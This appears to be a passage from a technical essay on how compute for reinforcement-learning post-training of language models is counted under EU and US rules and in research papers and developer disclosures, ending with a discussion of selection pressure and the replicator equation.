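Much of the sampling time is spent waiting, so engineers can shorten it without changing what the policy learns. Gholipour and colleagues distinguish between reducing the GPU time needed to produce a given set of rollouts and reducing the number of rollouts needed for learning. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compare are reported to do both.

Speculative decoding makes rollouts faster. The policy checks several proposed tokens in one pass, so it reads its weights once for all of them instead of once per token. Exact versions accept or reject tokens in a way that doesn't change the probability of any answer. He et al. take the proposed tokens from the policy's earlier answers to the same prompt, and found that 75% to 95% of the tokens in those answers were reusable. Combined with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast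 as with existing systems, and they report no loss of accuracy.

Suppose that sampling takes 91 minutes of a 100-minute step, and exact speculative decoding makes it three times as fast. The step now takes 39 minutes, and sampling's share falls to 77%. GPU time falls, but the number of operations rises slightly because some proposed tokens are rejected. The policy still draws its answers from the same distribution, so the distribution of scores and advantages doesn't change, and neither does the pressure toward high-scoring answers.

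Scheduling changes may or may not alter the learning signal. Wang and colleagues move unfinished answers to emptier GPUs, which changes only where the work happens. Zhang and colleagues cut the idle share from 74% to under 6% by training on short answers as soon as they are ready and on long ones later. This changes the order in which the policy learns, and they report that the policy needed about 41% fewer samples to reach the same score on logic puzzles. Because the same change reduced idle time and improved learning, the time saved does not come only from using the GPUs more efficiently.

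Lower precision also speeds up sampling, because weights stored in fewer bits take less time to read. In Reflection's tests of the finished Beam model, an 8-bit version produced 1.6 times as many tokens per GPU as the 16-bit version at the same speed per user, and a 4-bit version produced 6 times as many. Part of the gain came from fitting the smaller versions on four GPUs instead of eight. But rounding the weights changes the policy slightly. The 4-bit and 16-bit versions agreed on the most likely next token 96.8% of the time.

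Small differences like these can accumulate over a long answer. Xi and colleagues tested the common practice of sampling in 8 bits and training in 16. With answers of up to 4,000 tokens, it did about as well as using 16 bits for both, but at 16,000 tokens accuracy collapsed after only 20 steps. The trainer was updating a policy that differed slightly from the one that had written the answers. They fixed this by using the same 8-bit arithmetic for both, which kept accuracy within about 1% of 16-bit training. It made sampling up to 1.33 times as fast for a model with 32 billion weights and training up to 1.41 times as fast for one with 8 billion. On the smaller model, whole steps were up to 1.16 times as fast.

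## What do laws, estimators and research papers count?

Anyone reporting a model's compute has to decide which operations to count. The European Union has one definition for most models and a broader one for the largest, but neither makes clear how to count RL rollouts. California's law names RL but does not break it down into parts. Research papers count between 6N and 12N FLOPs per token for nearly the same training, and that choice can determine which of two methods looks more efficient.

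### Two definitions in the EU guidelines

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and further duties when a model poses "systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is treated as posing systemic risk unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had proposed 10²² FLOPs, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

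The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The guidelines date from 18 July 2025, and the Commission's page showed no revision as of 1 May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026. The year is probably an error for 2025, since the day and month match.

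An annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter [weight] updates". For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used for training. Providers must also use the cumulative figure to check whether a model has systemic risk, so a developer close to the 10²⁵ threshold cannot stay below it by choosing the narrower definition.

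As a general rule, the cumulative figure includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

| Compute used for | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
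| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not required |
| Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming | Not required |
| Experiments that help only through what the researchers learn | Not required |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Not required |
| Training reward models and value functions (critics) | Not required |
| Recalculating activations to save memory | Not required |

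In the Commission's example of discarded samples, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, because finding the best 10 required generating the other 90.

The exclusion for experiments could leave out a lot of compute. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on compute for research and development.

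In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The developer has to count the compute used to generate those outputs if they are not public, but can leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list distillation among the legal loopholes in compute thresholds, along with fine-tuning, model expansion and inference.

### Are rollouts synthetic data?

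The annex does not mention rollouts, but the case for counting them under the cumulative definition is strong. A policy generates its rollouts, the developer trains on them, and they are usually not public, so they fit the description of non-public synthetic data. Even if "synthetic data" means only a dataset prepared before training, the general rule still applies, because training on rollouts requires generating them.

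The 100-sample example also covers best-of-n sampling followed by fine-tuning on the winner. It probably covers GRPO groups that the developer drops because every answer got the same score. As with the 90 rejected samples in the example, the developer had to generate those groups to find out that they were useless. Dropping them is a routine step in producing the final model, unlike the failed experiments in generating synthetic data that the Commission excludes. Those experiments contribute only through the lessons researchers draw from them.

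The narrow definition is harder to apply. Sampling is necessary for the update, but whether it contributes "directly" is debatable, because the trainer calculates the gradient from its own forward and backward passes and the generator's passes only supply the text. The annex's structure supports leaving sampling out. The Commission first requires providers to include compute that directly contributes to updates, then adds synthetic data generation to the cumulative total as a separate item. That item would be largely unnecessary if generating training data already counted as a direct contribution.

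It is also unclear whether scoring counts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run one. Running it during RL is not "purely diagnostic", because the scores determine how the weights change, so the general rule suggests including that compute in the cumulative total. But in its example of choosing the best 10 of 100 samples, which requires some way of judging all 100, the Commission mentions only the compute used to generate the samples. It is similarly unclear whether running the reference model counts.

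The PPO recipe described earlier, with four models of N weights each, shows how far the readings diverge:

| Reading | What it includes | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition, without sampling | Policy update | 6N |
| Cumulative, with rollouts as synthetic data | Policy update and sampling | 8N |
| Cumulative, with all forward-only passes | The above, plus running the reward model, reference model and critic | 14N |
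| Everything in the recipe | The above, plus training the critic | 20N |

I think 14N is the best reading of the cumulative definition, because the Commission excludes training the critic but gives no reason to exclude running it. A critic that shares weights with the policy would complicate this. Training it also changes the policy's weights, and providers have to count training that does that, but the exclusion for auxiliary models applies even when the auxiliary model is the same as the model in question.

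### How providers may estimate the total

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate the compute, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8×10²⁴ FLOPs could therefore have used as much as 1.04×10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk.

This margin allows for uncertainty about the amounts, and it probably doesn't justify leaving out a whole stage on purpose. In the simplest RL recipe, a provider who counts the update but not the sampling reports 6N when the run used 8N. The true RL figure is then 33% higher than the reported one, although the error is a smaller fraction of the model's total training.

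One of the two methods the Commission describes estimates compute from the model's architecture. For large conventional language models, it uses the formula 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. This is the familiar 6N per token, and it works well for pretraining. In RL, the formula leaves out sampling if D includes only the tokens that the trainer processes.

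The Commission also gives a more general formula, but its text and equation differ. The text multiplies the number of full passes (a forward and a backward pass) by the operations per full pass. The equation uses the number of forward passes instead. The two numbers are equal in pretraining, but RL has many forward passes without a backward pass.

The retail agent that Gill and colleagues trained, whose generator processed about 23 times as many tokens as its trainer, shows the size of the difference. There are three possible totals:

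- Counting 6N for each token trained on gives 5.3×10¹⁸ FLOPs.
- Counting 2N for each token in generation and 6N for each token in training gives 4.6×10¹⁹.
- Counting 6N for every token that went through a forward pass, as the equation literally requires, gives 1.3×10²⁰.

The highest total is 24 times the lowest. The middle total best matches the work done in sampling and updating, and the guidelines don't prohibit a provider from using it.

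In the other method, which is based on hardware, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation. This counts sampling automatically if the provider includes the chips that generated the rollouts, but the result is only as accurate as the utilisation figure. In one of the Commission's worked examples, 370,000 hours on H100 GPUs at an assumed 50% utilisation come to 6.5×10²³ FLOPs. If a developer used the same GPU-hours for RL at 5% utilisation, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume in their main text, the total would be 6.6×10²², which is below the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models.

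Providers have to count operations of every precision equally, so low-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total. A developer who switches sampling from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may save GPU time but reports the same number of operations.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the Commission's research service, discusses the same two methods and the need to standardise them. It also covers how a regulator could verify a declared training run or detect an undeclared one. According to the European Commission (2025), work by the group of experts behind this series of studies informed the guidelines.

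### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a firm that further trains an existing model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training compute exceeds a third of the original model's. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOPs if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3×10²² if it does not.

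The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number of FLOPs would cover smaller modifications of large models than of small ones. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and described the rule as primarily forward-looking. It says in its questions and answers that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold. A firm that crosses it has to document only its modification, but if the original model has systemic risk, the firm also takes on the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

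The rule applies only when another firm does the training. If the original developer adds an RL stage, the compute for that stage counts toward the same model's cumulative total, however it compares in size with pretraining.

The definition of training compute matters for this rule too. Suppose a firm starts with an ordinary model trained with 3×10²⁴ FLOPs, so that the threshold for its modification is 10²⁴. The firm trains the model as an agent using 5×10²⁴ FLOPs, 89% for generation and 11% for updates, as in the run by Gill and colleagues. If sampling counts, the firm has used five times the threshold, whereas if only the updates count, it has used 5.5×10²³ FLOPs and is below the threshold, even though its run used more compute than the original training.

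This case is unlikely today, but it shows a weakness in using the narrow definition for RL. The Commission justified the one-third threshold by the amount of data and the expected change in the model, assuming that operations are proportional to the number of weights times the number of training examples. That describes supervised fine-tuning reasonably well, but in agentic RL most of the operations may go to text that never reaches the trainer.

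### The American laws and the case for itemising

California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications. The law removes one doubt that the EU annex leaves open by naming RL. Compute used for RL most naturally includes sampling and scoring, since both are part of RL. It is less clear whether a developer must also count the training of a reward model, because the definition has no list of exclusions like the EU's.

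The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but added that the compute had to cost more than $100 million. Cost depends largely on GPU time, so sampling makes up a larger share of the cost than of the operation count. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, whereas the EU lets the developer of such a model leave out most of the upstream compute. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

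Legislators have practical reasons to prefer a narrow count. Under the AI Act, a provider must estimate its cumulative compute before the large pretraining run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Update compute is fairly easy to plan, but sampling compute is harder to predict because answers can get longer during RL, as they did in the maths run by He and colleagues. A narrow count also burdens small firms less. If evaluations counted, a developer near a threshold would have a reason to run fewer of them.

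The main reason to count broadly is that compute used outside weight updates can also improve a model. If only updates counted, a developer could generate a hundred answers to each question, train on the best one, and report almost none of the compute. The EU's rule on discarded samples prevents this for models near the upper threshold. A broad count also makes it harder to avoid a threshold by moving work from one stage or company to another.

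Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting everything upstream and itemising it. They want rules that are hard to game, do not discourage developers from reducing risks, and work consistently across companies and jurisdictions. Itemising seems to me the most useful part of the proposal, because a single total, even a correct one, doesn't let readers apply their own definition. For the PPO recipe above, a developer would list each model's passes separately. Readers could then take the 6N for the policy update if they preferred the narrow definition, or add up all the passes to get 20N for the whole recipe.

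### What research papers count

Researchers also have to choose what to count when they compare training methods at equal compute. Their conventions differ partly because their training recipes differ, but also because they include different parts of the computation.

| Convention | FLOPs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes only | 6N per token trained on | The Commission's formula for large language models |
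| Sampling and update | 8N per rollout token | *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* |
| Sampling, reference model and update | 10N per rollout token | Shen and colleagues |
| The same, plus an allowance for software overhead | 12N per rollout token | *sGPO* |
| Separate token counts for generator and trainer | 2N per token generated or read, 6N per token trained on | Gill and colleagues |
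| Equal update compute for both methods | 6N per token trained on, with sampling outside the budget | *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* |

Figures per rollout token can be very inaccurate for methods that discard or reuse rollouts. Separate token counts avoid this problem, but the researcher still has to decide whether to count cached text again.

Three versions of GRPO show how a matched budget can favour one method. The first trains once on every rollout. The second generates four times as many tokens and trains on the best quarter. The third trains twice on every rollout. The table gives the compute for each token the trainer processes, excluding scoring and any reference model. The last column uses the earlier illustrative utilisation of 5% for sampling and 35% for the update.

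| Method | Updates only | Sampling and updates | GPU time, in relative units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train once on every rollout | 6N | 8N | 57N |
| Train on the best quarter | 6N | 14N | 177N |
| Train twice on every rollout | 6N | 7N | 37N |

If all three methods get the same update budget, they train on the same number of tokens, but the method that keeps the best quarter uses 75% more operations than ordinary GRPO and about three times the GPU time. If it performs best, the extra sampling may be the reason. A budget that covered both sampling and updates would let it train on only 57% as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, so performing best under that budget would be a stronger result.

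Comparing methods at equal update compute favors a filter, but it understates the advantage of a method that reuses rollouts. Such a method uses 12.5% fewer operations and 35% less GPU time than ordinary GRPO at the same update compute.

Counting only updates makes some comparisons meaningless. Evolution strategies have no backward pass, so their training would appear to take no compute, although they took only somewhat fewer operations than GRPO in the comparison described earlier. An update-only count would also not show how much generation Gill and colleagues saved by stopping rollouts early.

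Comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and RL have a similar problem. Suppose a researcher counts 6N per token for both methods and gives them equal compute budgets. RL also has to generate its tokens, so it actually uses 8N per token, a third more than fine-tuning. But if another language model wrote the answers for fine-tuning, generating those took compute too. A developer who already has the answers can leave that compute out, but one who is deciding whether to produce them needs to include it.

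Leaving out scoring favours methods whose judges use a lot of compute. A run with Wilhelm and Kao's process reward model would appear to use the same compute as one with rule-based rewards, although it takes 58% more operations per token with full-weight training at the model sizes Wilhelm and Kao used.

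## How far does a reported post-training share move with the counting rule?

The same RL run can count as 1% of a model's pretraining compute or as 9%, depending on which passes the developer includes and whether it measures operations or GPU time. Moving the line between pretraining and post-training can change the figure even more. Most developers who have disclosed a share haven't said which rule they used, so their figures are hard to compare.

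### One run under every rule

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. At 6N FLOPs per token, this takes 1.8×10²⁴ FLOPs. In the RL stage, the policy generates 300 billion tokens, and a reward model of the same size scores all of them. After seeing the scores, the developer keeps a third of the rollouts. The reference model processes those 100 billion tokens, and the developer trains the policy on them in one pass.

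The table converts operations into GPU-hours for a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sampling runs at 5% utilisation and everything else, including pretraining, at 35%.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOPs per token | FLOPs | Relative to pretraining | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion | 6N | 1.8×10²⁴ | 100% | 1,430,000 |
| Sampling | 300 billion | 2N | 1.8×10²² | 1.0% | 100,000 |
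| Scoring | 300 billion | 2N | 1.8×10²² | 1.0% | 14,300 |
| Reference model | 100 billion | 2N | 6×10²¹ | 0.3% | 4,800 |
| Policy update | 100 billion | 6N | 1.8×10²² | 1.0% | 14,300 |
| All of RL | – | – | 6×10²² | 3.3% | 133,000 |

Sampling and the update take equal numbers of operations here because the generator processes exactly three tokens for each one trained on. The developer could report any of these figures:

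- Updates alone come to 1.0% of pretraining.
- Sampling and updates come to 2.0%.
- All the operations come to 3.3%.
- GPU time comes to 9.3%, three quarters of it for sampling.

All four describe one run that ended with one set of weights.

An outsider who knows only the number of generated tokens could get a fifth answer. A recipe with a reference model and a reward model takes 12N operations per rollout token if the trainer uses every rollout. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would take 6.0% of pretraining compute. This is almost twice the true figure, because the trainer discarded two thirds of the text.

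Dividing by total training compute instead of pretraining compute lowers a small share only slightly, so the 9.3% becomes 8.5%. A large share falls much more, from 300% to 75% if post-training uses three times as much compute as pretraining.

### Utilisation and the boundaries of a stage

The GPU-time figure depends on engineering as well as on the training recipe. If exact speculative decoding made sampling three times as fast, RL would take 67,000 GPU-hours and its share of GPU time would fall from 9.3% to 4.7%, with no change in what the policy learns.

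An outsider's estimate also depends on the utilisation they assume. Under opposite pairings of the ends of Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges for pretraining and RL, the invented run's 3.3% of operations becomes anything from 2.5% to 23% of pretraining's GPU time. With the lower RL range in their appendix, the range is 5% to 117%. These pairings are extreme, and the true figure would usually lie well inside the ranges, but an estimate of GPU time made without measured utilisation is very imprecise.

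The boundary between stages can affect the share more than any choice about passes. Developers often finish pretraining on mathematics, code and other text that they consider especially useful. Suppose the last trillion of the 10 trillion tokens were text of this kind. If the developer counts that phase as post-training, post-training takes 2.4×10²³ FLOPs and pretraining 1.62×10²⁴, so the share rises from 3.3% to 15% even though the RL is unchanged.

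The share also depends on whether the count includes the experiments that preceded the final run. Denain and Wu count only the compute used to train the released model, in both pretraining and post-training. They estimate that these final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% of the spending of two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, over later periods. If the final RL run in the example were likewise 9.6% of everything the developer spent on RL, all the RL work together would cost about 97% as much as the final pretraining run. This comparison includes experiments for RL but not for pretraining, yet a company that says it "spent as much on RL as on pretraining" could mean it this way.

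### A modifier at the one-third line

A firm that modifies someone else's model can fall on either side of the EU's one-third threshold, depending on which compute is counted. Suppose the developer releases the pretrained model above, and another firm applies the same RL recipe at twelve times the scale. The threshold for this firm is 6×10²³ FLOPs.

| What counts | FLOPs | Relative to the original | Over the line? |
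|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 2.2×10²³ | 12% | No |
| Sampling and updates | 4.3×10²³ | 24% | No |
| All passes | 7.2×10²³ | 40% | Yes |

In the earlier retail agent example, the firm's position depended on whether sampling counts. Here the firm is below the threshold even with sampling included, and it crosses only if the passes through the reward model and reference model also count, which the guidelines leave unclear. The firm's RL run would take 1.6 million GPU-hours, 12% more than the original pretraining.

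Replacing the reward model with a verifier would lower the firm's share to 28% even if all passes count. Two firms could therefore generate the same amount of text and train on the same amount, but have different legal duties because only one of them used a neural network for scoring.

### What developers have disclosed

The table expresses each disclosure relative to pretraining. The larger figures are not necessarily measurements of the same thing as the smaller ones.

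| Model | Relative to pretraining | Unit | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.6% | Apparently operations | RLHF and ordinary next-token training |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 5.5% | GPU-hours | RL for two models, and data for fine-tuning |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | 0.5% | GPU-hours | RL for reasoning |
| Grok 4, 2025 | About 100% | Not stated | RL |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | Over 10% | "Cost" | Post-training |
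| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Over 100% | Not stated | Post-training |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | About 300% | Not stated | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and RL |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | About 570% | Not stated | Continued pretraining and RL |

### InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOPs. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and the full RLHF model took 60, or 1.6% of pretraining. The paper cites these numbers as evidence that making a model more aligned takes little compute compared with pretraining it.

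Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to ordinary pretraining mixed into the RL stage, rather than to RL itself. OpenAI added the pretraining because its first RLHF models had become worse at some standard language tasks. The trainer calculated one gradient from the rollouts, then another from text in GPT-3's training data, and added them together. According to an appendix, the run had 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer, and used eight times as many pretraining examples, or about 2.05 million.

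The paper doesn't give the length of those examples, but the models had a context window of about 2,000 tokens. If each example filled a 2,048-token window, training processed 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining text. At 6N FLOPs per token, that would take 51 petaflop/s-days.

We can put an upper bound on the RL compute. The researchers dropped prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and capped answers at about 1,000, so an episode could not exceed roughly 2,048 tokens. The reward model and critic had only 6 billion weights each, so running them alongside the policy took little compute.

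| Part of the run | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Next-token training on pretraining text | 51 |
| Policy updates on rollouts | At most 6.4 |
| Sampling | At most 2.1 |
| Reference model | At most 2.1 |
| Reward model and critic, including the critic's training | At most 0.4 |
| Total | At most 62 |

The reported 60 fits this reconstruction well. It would be hard to reach without long pretraining examples, because the RL passes account for at most 11 even if every episode had the maximum length, and the prompts averaged only 166 tokens. On these numbers, about 85% of the compute reported for the RLHF model went to the same kind of training as pretraining. Without that training, the share falls from 1.6% to about 0.25%, and the policy updates on rollouts come to less than 0.2%.

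The reconstruction assumes that OpenAI counted operations in the usual way. The figure for supervised fine-tuning gives some support to both that assumption and the one about length. Training made 16 passes over 12,725 examples. If each example filled a 2,048-token window, the total is 5.1 petaflop/s-days, close to the reported 4.9. But the prompts averaged about 400 tokens and the answers were short, so the actual text would have needed only about 1 petaflop/s-day. OpenAI may therefore have counted padding, the filler that brings short examples up to a common length.

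Even so, we can't tell from the total which RL passes OpenAI included. With every episode at full length, the result is close to 60 whether we count only updates (57), add sampling (59), or also add the other models (62).

### GPU-hours at DeepSeek and NVIDIA

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 147,000 GPU-hours for its reasoning model R1. About 101,000 of these went to R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with RL alone, 5,000 to producing data for supervised fine-tuning, and 41,000 to R1 itself. Pretraining the base model, V3, took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip. Post-training used 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining if R1-Zero is counted, and 1.7% if it is not.

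Including R1-Zero is reasonable because DeepSeek edited some of its answers and used them as early training data for R1. But only the smaller figure measures the compute that directly produced R1's released weights. Neither figure is a share of operations. If RL at DeepSeek had the same mix of passes and utilisation as the invented run, the 5.5% of GPU time would be about 2% of operations.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, released later in 2025, the company said the post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. "Cost" suggests money or GPU-hours, and "exceeded" gives only a lower bound. The statement does not divide the budget between RL and other training, or between sampling and updates.

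NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had a much smaller share, partly because the two figures used to calculate it come from different companies. NVIDIA reported about 140,000 GPU-hours for the model's reasoning RL. It had built the model by compressing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours. Dividing NVIDIA's figure by Meta's gives 0.5%, but this leaves out the compute for NVIDIA's compression, further training on text and supervised fine-tuning, as well as the compute of the other models that wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

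### Grok 4 and GPT-5

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Commentators disagreed about what the chart measured. RL used about as many operations as pretraining if the chart showed operations, but far fewer if it showed GPU time.

One argument for a lower share uses Grok 4's token prices. xAI charged five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. Processing input uses a GPU about as efficiently as pretraining does, while generating output resembles sampling in RL. If prices follow GPU time and the two training stages took equal GPU time, RL would have used about 20% as many operations as pretraining. With the invented run's mix of sampling, scoring and updates, the figure would be 36%, because scoring and updates run at a higher utilisation than sampling. Both figures are estimates, since prices also reflect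 what customers will pay and xAI has not published the utilisation.

Only outside estimates exist for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models until recently had 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made additional post-training much more useful. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

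In that illustration, the cost of post-training stays the same, and its share rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining only because the pretraining run is smaller. A rising share is therefore weak evidence that a developer is doing more RL, unless the developer also discloses the size of the pretraining run.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI then scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as time and data allowed, which puts GPT-5's share above the old 1%, though how far above is uncertain. The article cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% in September 2024, post-training compute growing at that rate would have equaled an unchanged amount of pretraining compute by May 2025, three months before GPT-5's release. The article's numbers are therefore compatible with a share near 10% and with one above 100%.

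Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's training compute should include the training of a larger model that wrote synthetic data for it. In the illustration, if a developer used the $200 million model to write post-training data for the $20 million one and counted all of the larger model's pretraining as post-training, the reported share would be about 1,000%.

### Cursor's Composer models

The largest disclosed shares come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its Composer models to work in it. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor says that it scaled RL up 20-fold on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and that post-training compute "even surpasses" the compute used to pretrain that model. Cursor does not state the unit of compute, which passes it counted or which pretrained model it used. If it meant GPU time and its RL resembled the invented run, a post-training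 stage that took as much GPU time as pretraining would use 36% as many operations as pretraining, and its weight updates alone would use 11%.

For Composer 2, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, as the base model. According to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the total compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If the base's quarter was all pretraining, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had.

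But those three quarters include continued pretraining as well as RL. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, using sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage and then 256,000 for a shorter phase. It then did a brief round of supervised fine-tuning before starting RL. Continued pretraining is ordinary next-token training, so it should not count toward RL's share of the training, though it is reasonable to count it as Cursor's own contribution when asking who built the model.

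The report also describes training extra layers that predict several tokens ahead, so that Cursor can serve the model faster with speculative decoding. Cursor trained them partly alongside the rest of the model. A developer has to decide whether to include that compute in the total, since its purpose was to speed up serving.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a model built on the same Kimi checkpoint, again with both continued pretraining and RL. The most specific figures for it come from secondary accounts. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads a chart from Cursor as showing that 85% of the compute went to Cursor's additional training and RL, and 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The newsletter *Model Drop* also reports 85%, but describes it as the share used for Cursor's "own RL pipeline and post-training", which leaves out the continued pretraining.

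The difference in wording could change the result greatly. If all of the 85% was post-training, the ratio of post-training to pretraining is 85 to 15, or 567%. If half of it was instead continued pretraining, a proportion chosen only for illustration, post-training was 42.5% of the total and pretraining 57.5%, a ratio of 74%. The ratio also depends on how the base model is counted, because Kimi K2.5 builds on Kimi K2. Someone who counted only the later stage would divide 85 by 7.5 and get 1,133%.

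Composer 2.5's recipe also includes creating synthetic tasks, which is not clearly sampling, scoring or updating. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. To make one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the policy later has to rebuild it. The agent generates text before the policy attempts the task, so a count that starts with the first rollout would miss the agent's compute.

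In another method, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the tools that were actually available, at the point in a rollout where the policy went wrong. The model's probabilities with the hint then serve as a target for its probabilities without it. Computing that target takes an extra forward pass over the context, which could be long, since rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. The update depends on this pass, which neither generates nor scores the rollout. Cursor does not say whether its compute figures include such passes.

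## What is selection pressure on a model, and how is it measured?

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure selection pressure, which is how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. In an idealised version of RL, a single number describes it, and the formula does not include model size or answer length. Real training differs from this ideal, so most researchers instead use KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved. This works fairly well for comparing runs of the same method but badly for comparing different methods.

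### Three quantities under one name

Recent papers use "pressure" differently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, limit optimization pressure by capping the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, by Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), pressure is stronger where the penalty on KL divergence is effectively weaker. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) measures pressure by progress through training for supervised fine-tuning, and by a coefficient on the reward for DPO and RLHF. A larger β means less pressure in Matrenok and colleagues' formulas but more in Aouad and colleagues'.

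It helps to separate three quantities:

- The pressure applied is how much the training procedure multiplies the odds of a better answer for a given difference in score.
- The information in the feedback is how much the scores tell the trainer about which answers are better. A pass/fail test gives at most one bit per answer.
- The movement of the policy is how far its distribution over answers ends up from where it began.

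A trainer that collects a million scores and then makes one tiny weight update has a lot of information but applies little selection pressure. A policy that already passes every test will not change, however large the step size. A policy can also change a lot without selection, for example by picking up a new style of greeting that doesn't affect its scores.

### Answers as a competing population

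For a single prompt, the policy gives each possible answer y a probability π(y), the answer earns a reward r(y), and r̄ is the average reward over all answers. We assume, unrealistically, that each answer has its own adjustable number, or logit, and that the policy turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Ordinary gradient ascent changes the logit of y at the rate π(y)[r(y) − r̄]. The factor π(y) means that the logit of a rare answer hardly moves, however good the answer is. A natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, instead of how much the logits change. For a softmax policy this cancels the factor π(y), so each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's advantage, r(y) − r̄. The probabilities then follow

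dπ(y)/dt = π(y)[r(y) − r̄].

Biologists call this the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a model of a population in which strategies spread when they do better than average. Here the population is the set of answers, and reward takes the place of fitness.

The growth of the average reward follows directly. Multiplying both sides by r(y) and adding up over all answers gives

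dr̄/dt = Σ π(y) r(y)[r(y) − r̄] = Var(r).

The average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. This is a simple form of Fisher's fundamental theorem from biology. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) derives it for types with constant fitness and notes that selection ends when the variance reaches zero, as it did in the median exercise once all eight functions passed. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) adds that the full change in mean fitness equals the variance only in special cases. In RL, the equality would fail if the developer retrained the reward model during the run, because the same answer would then earn a different reward.

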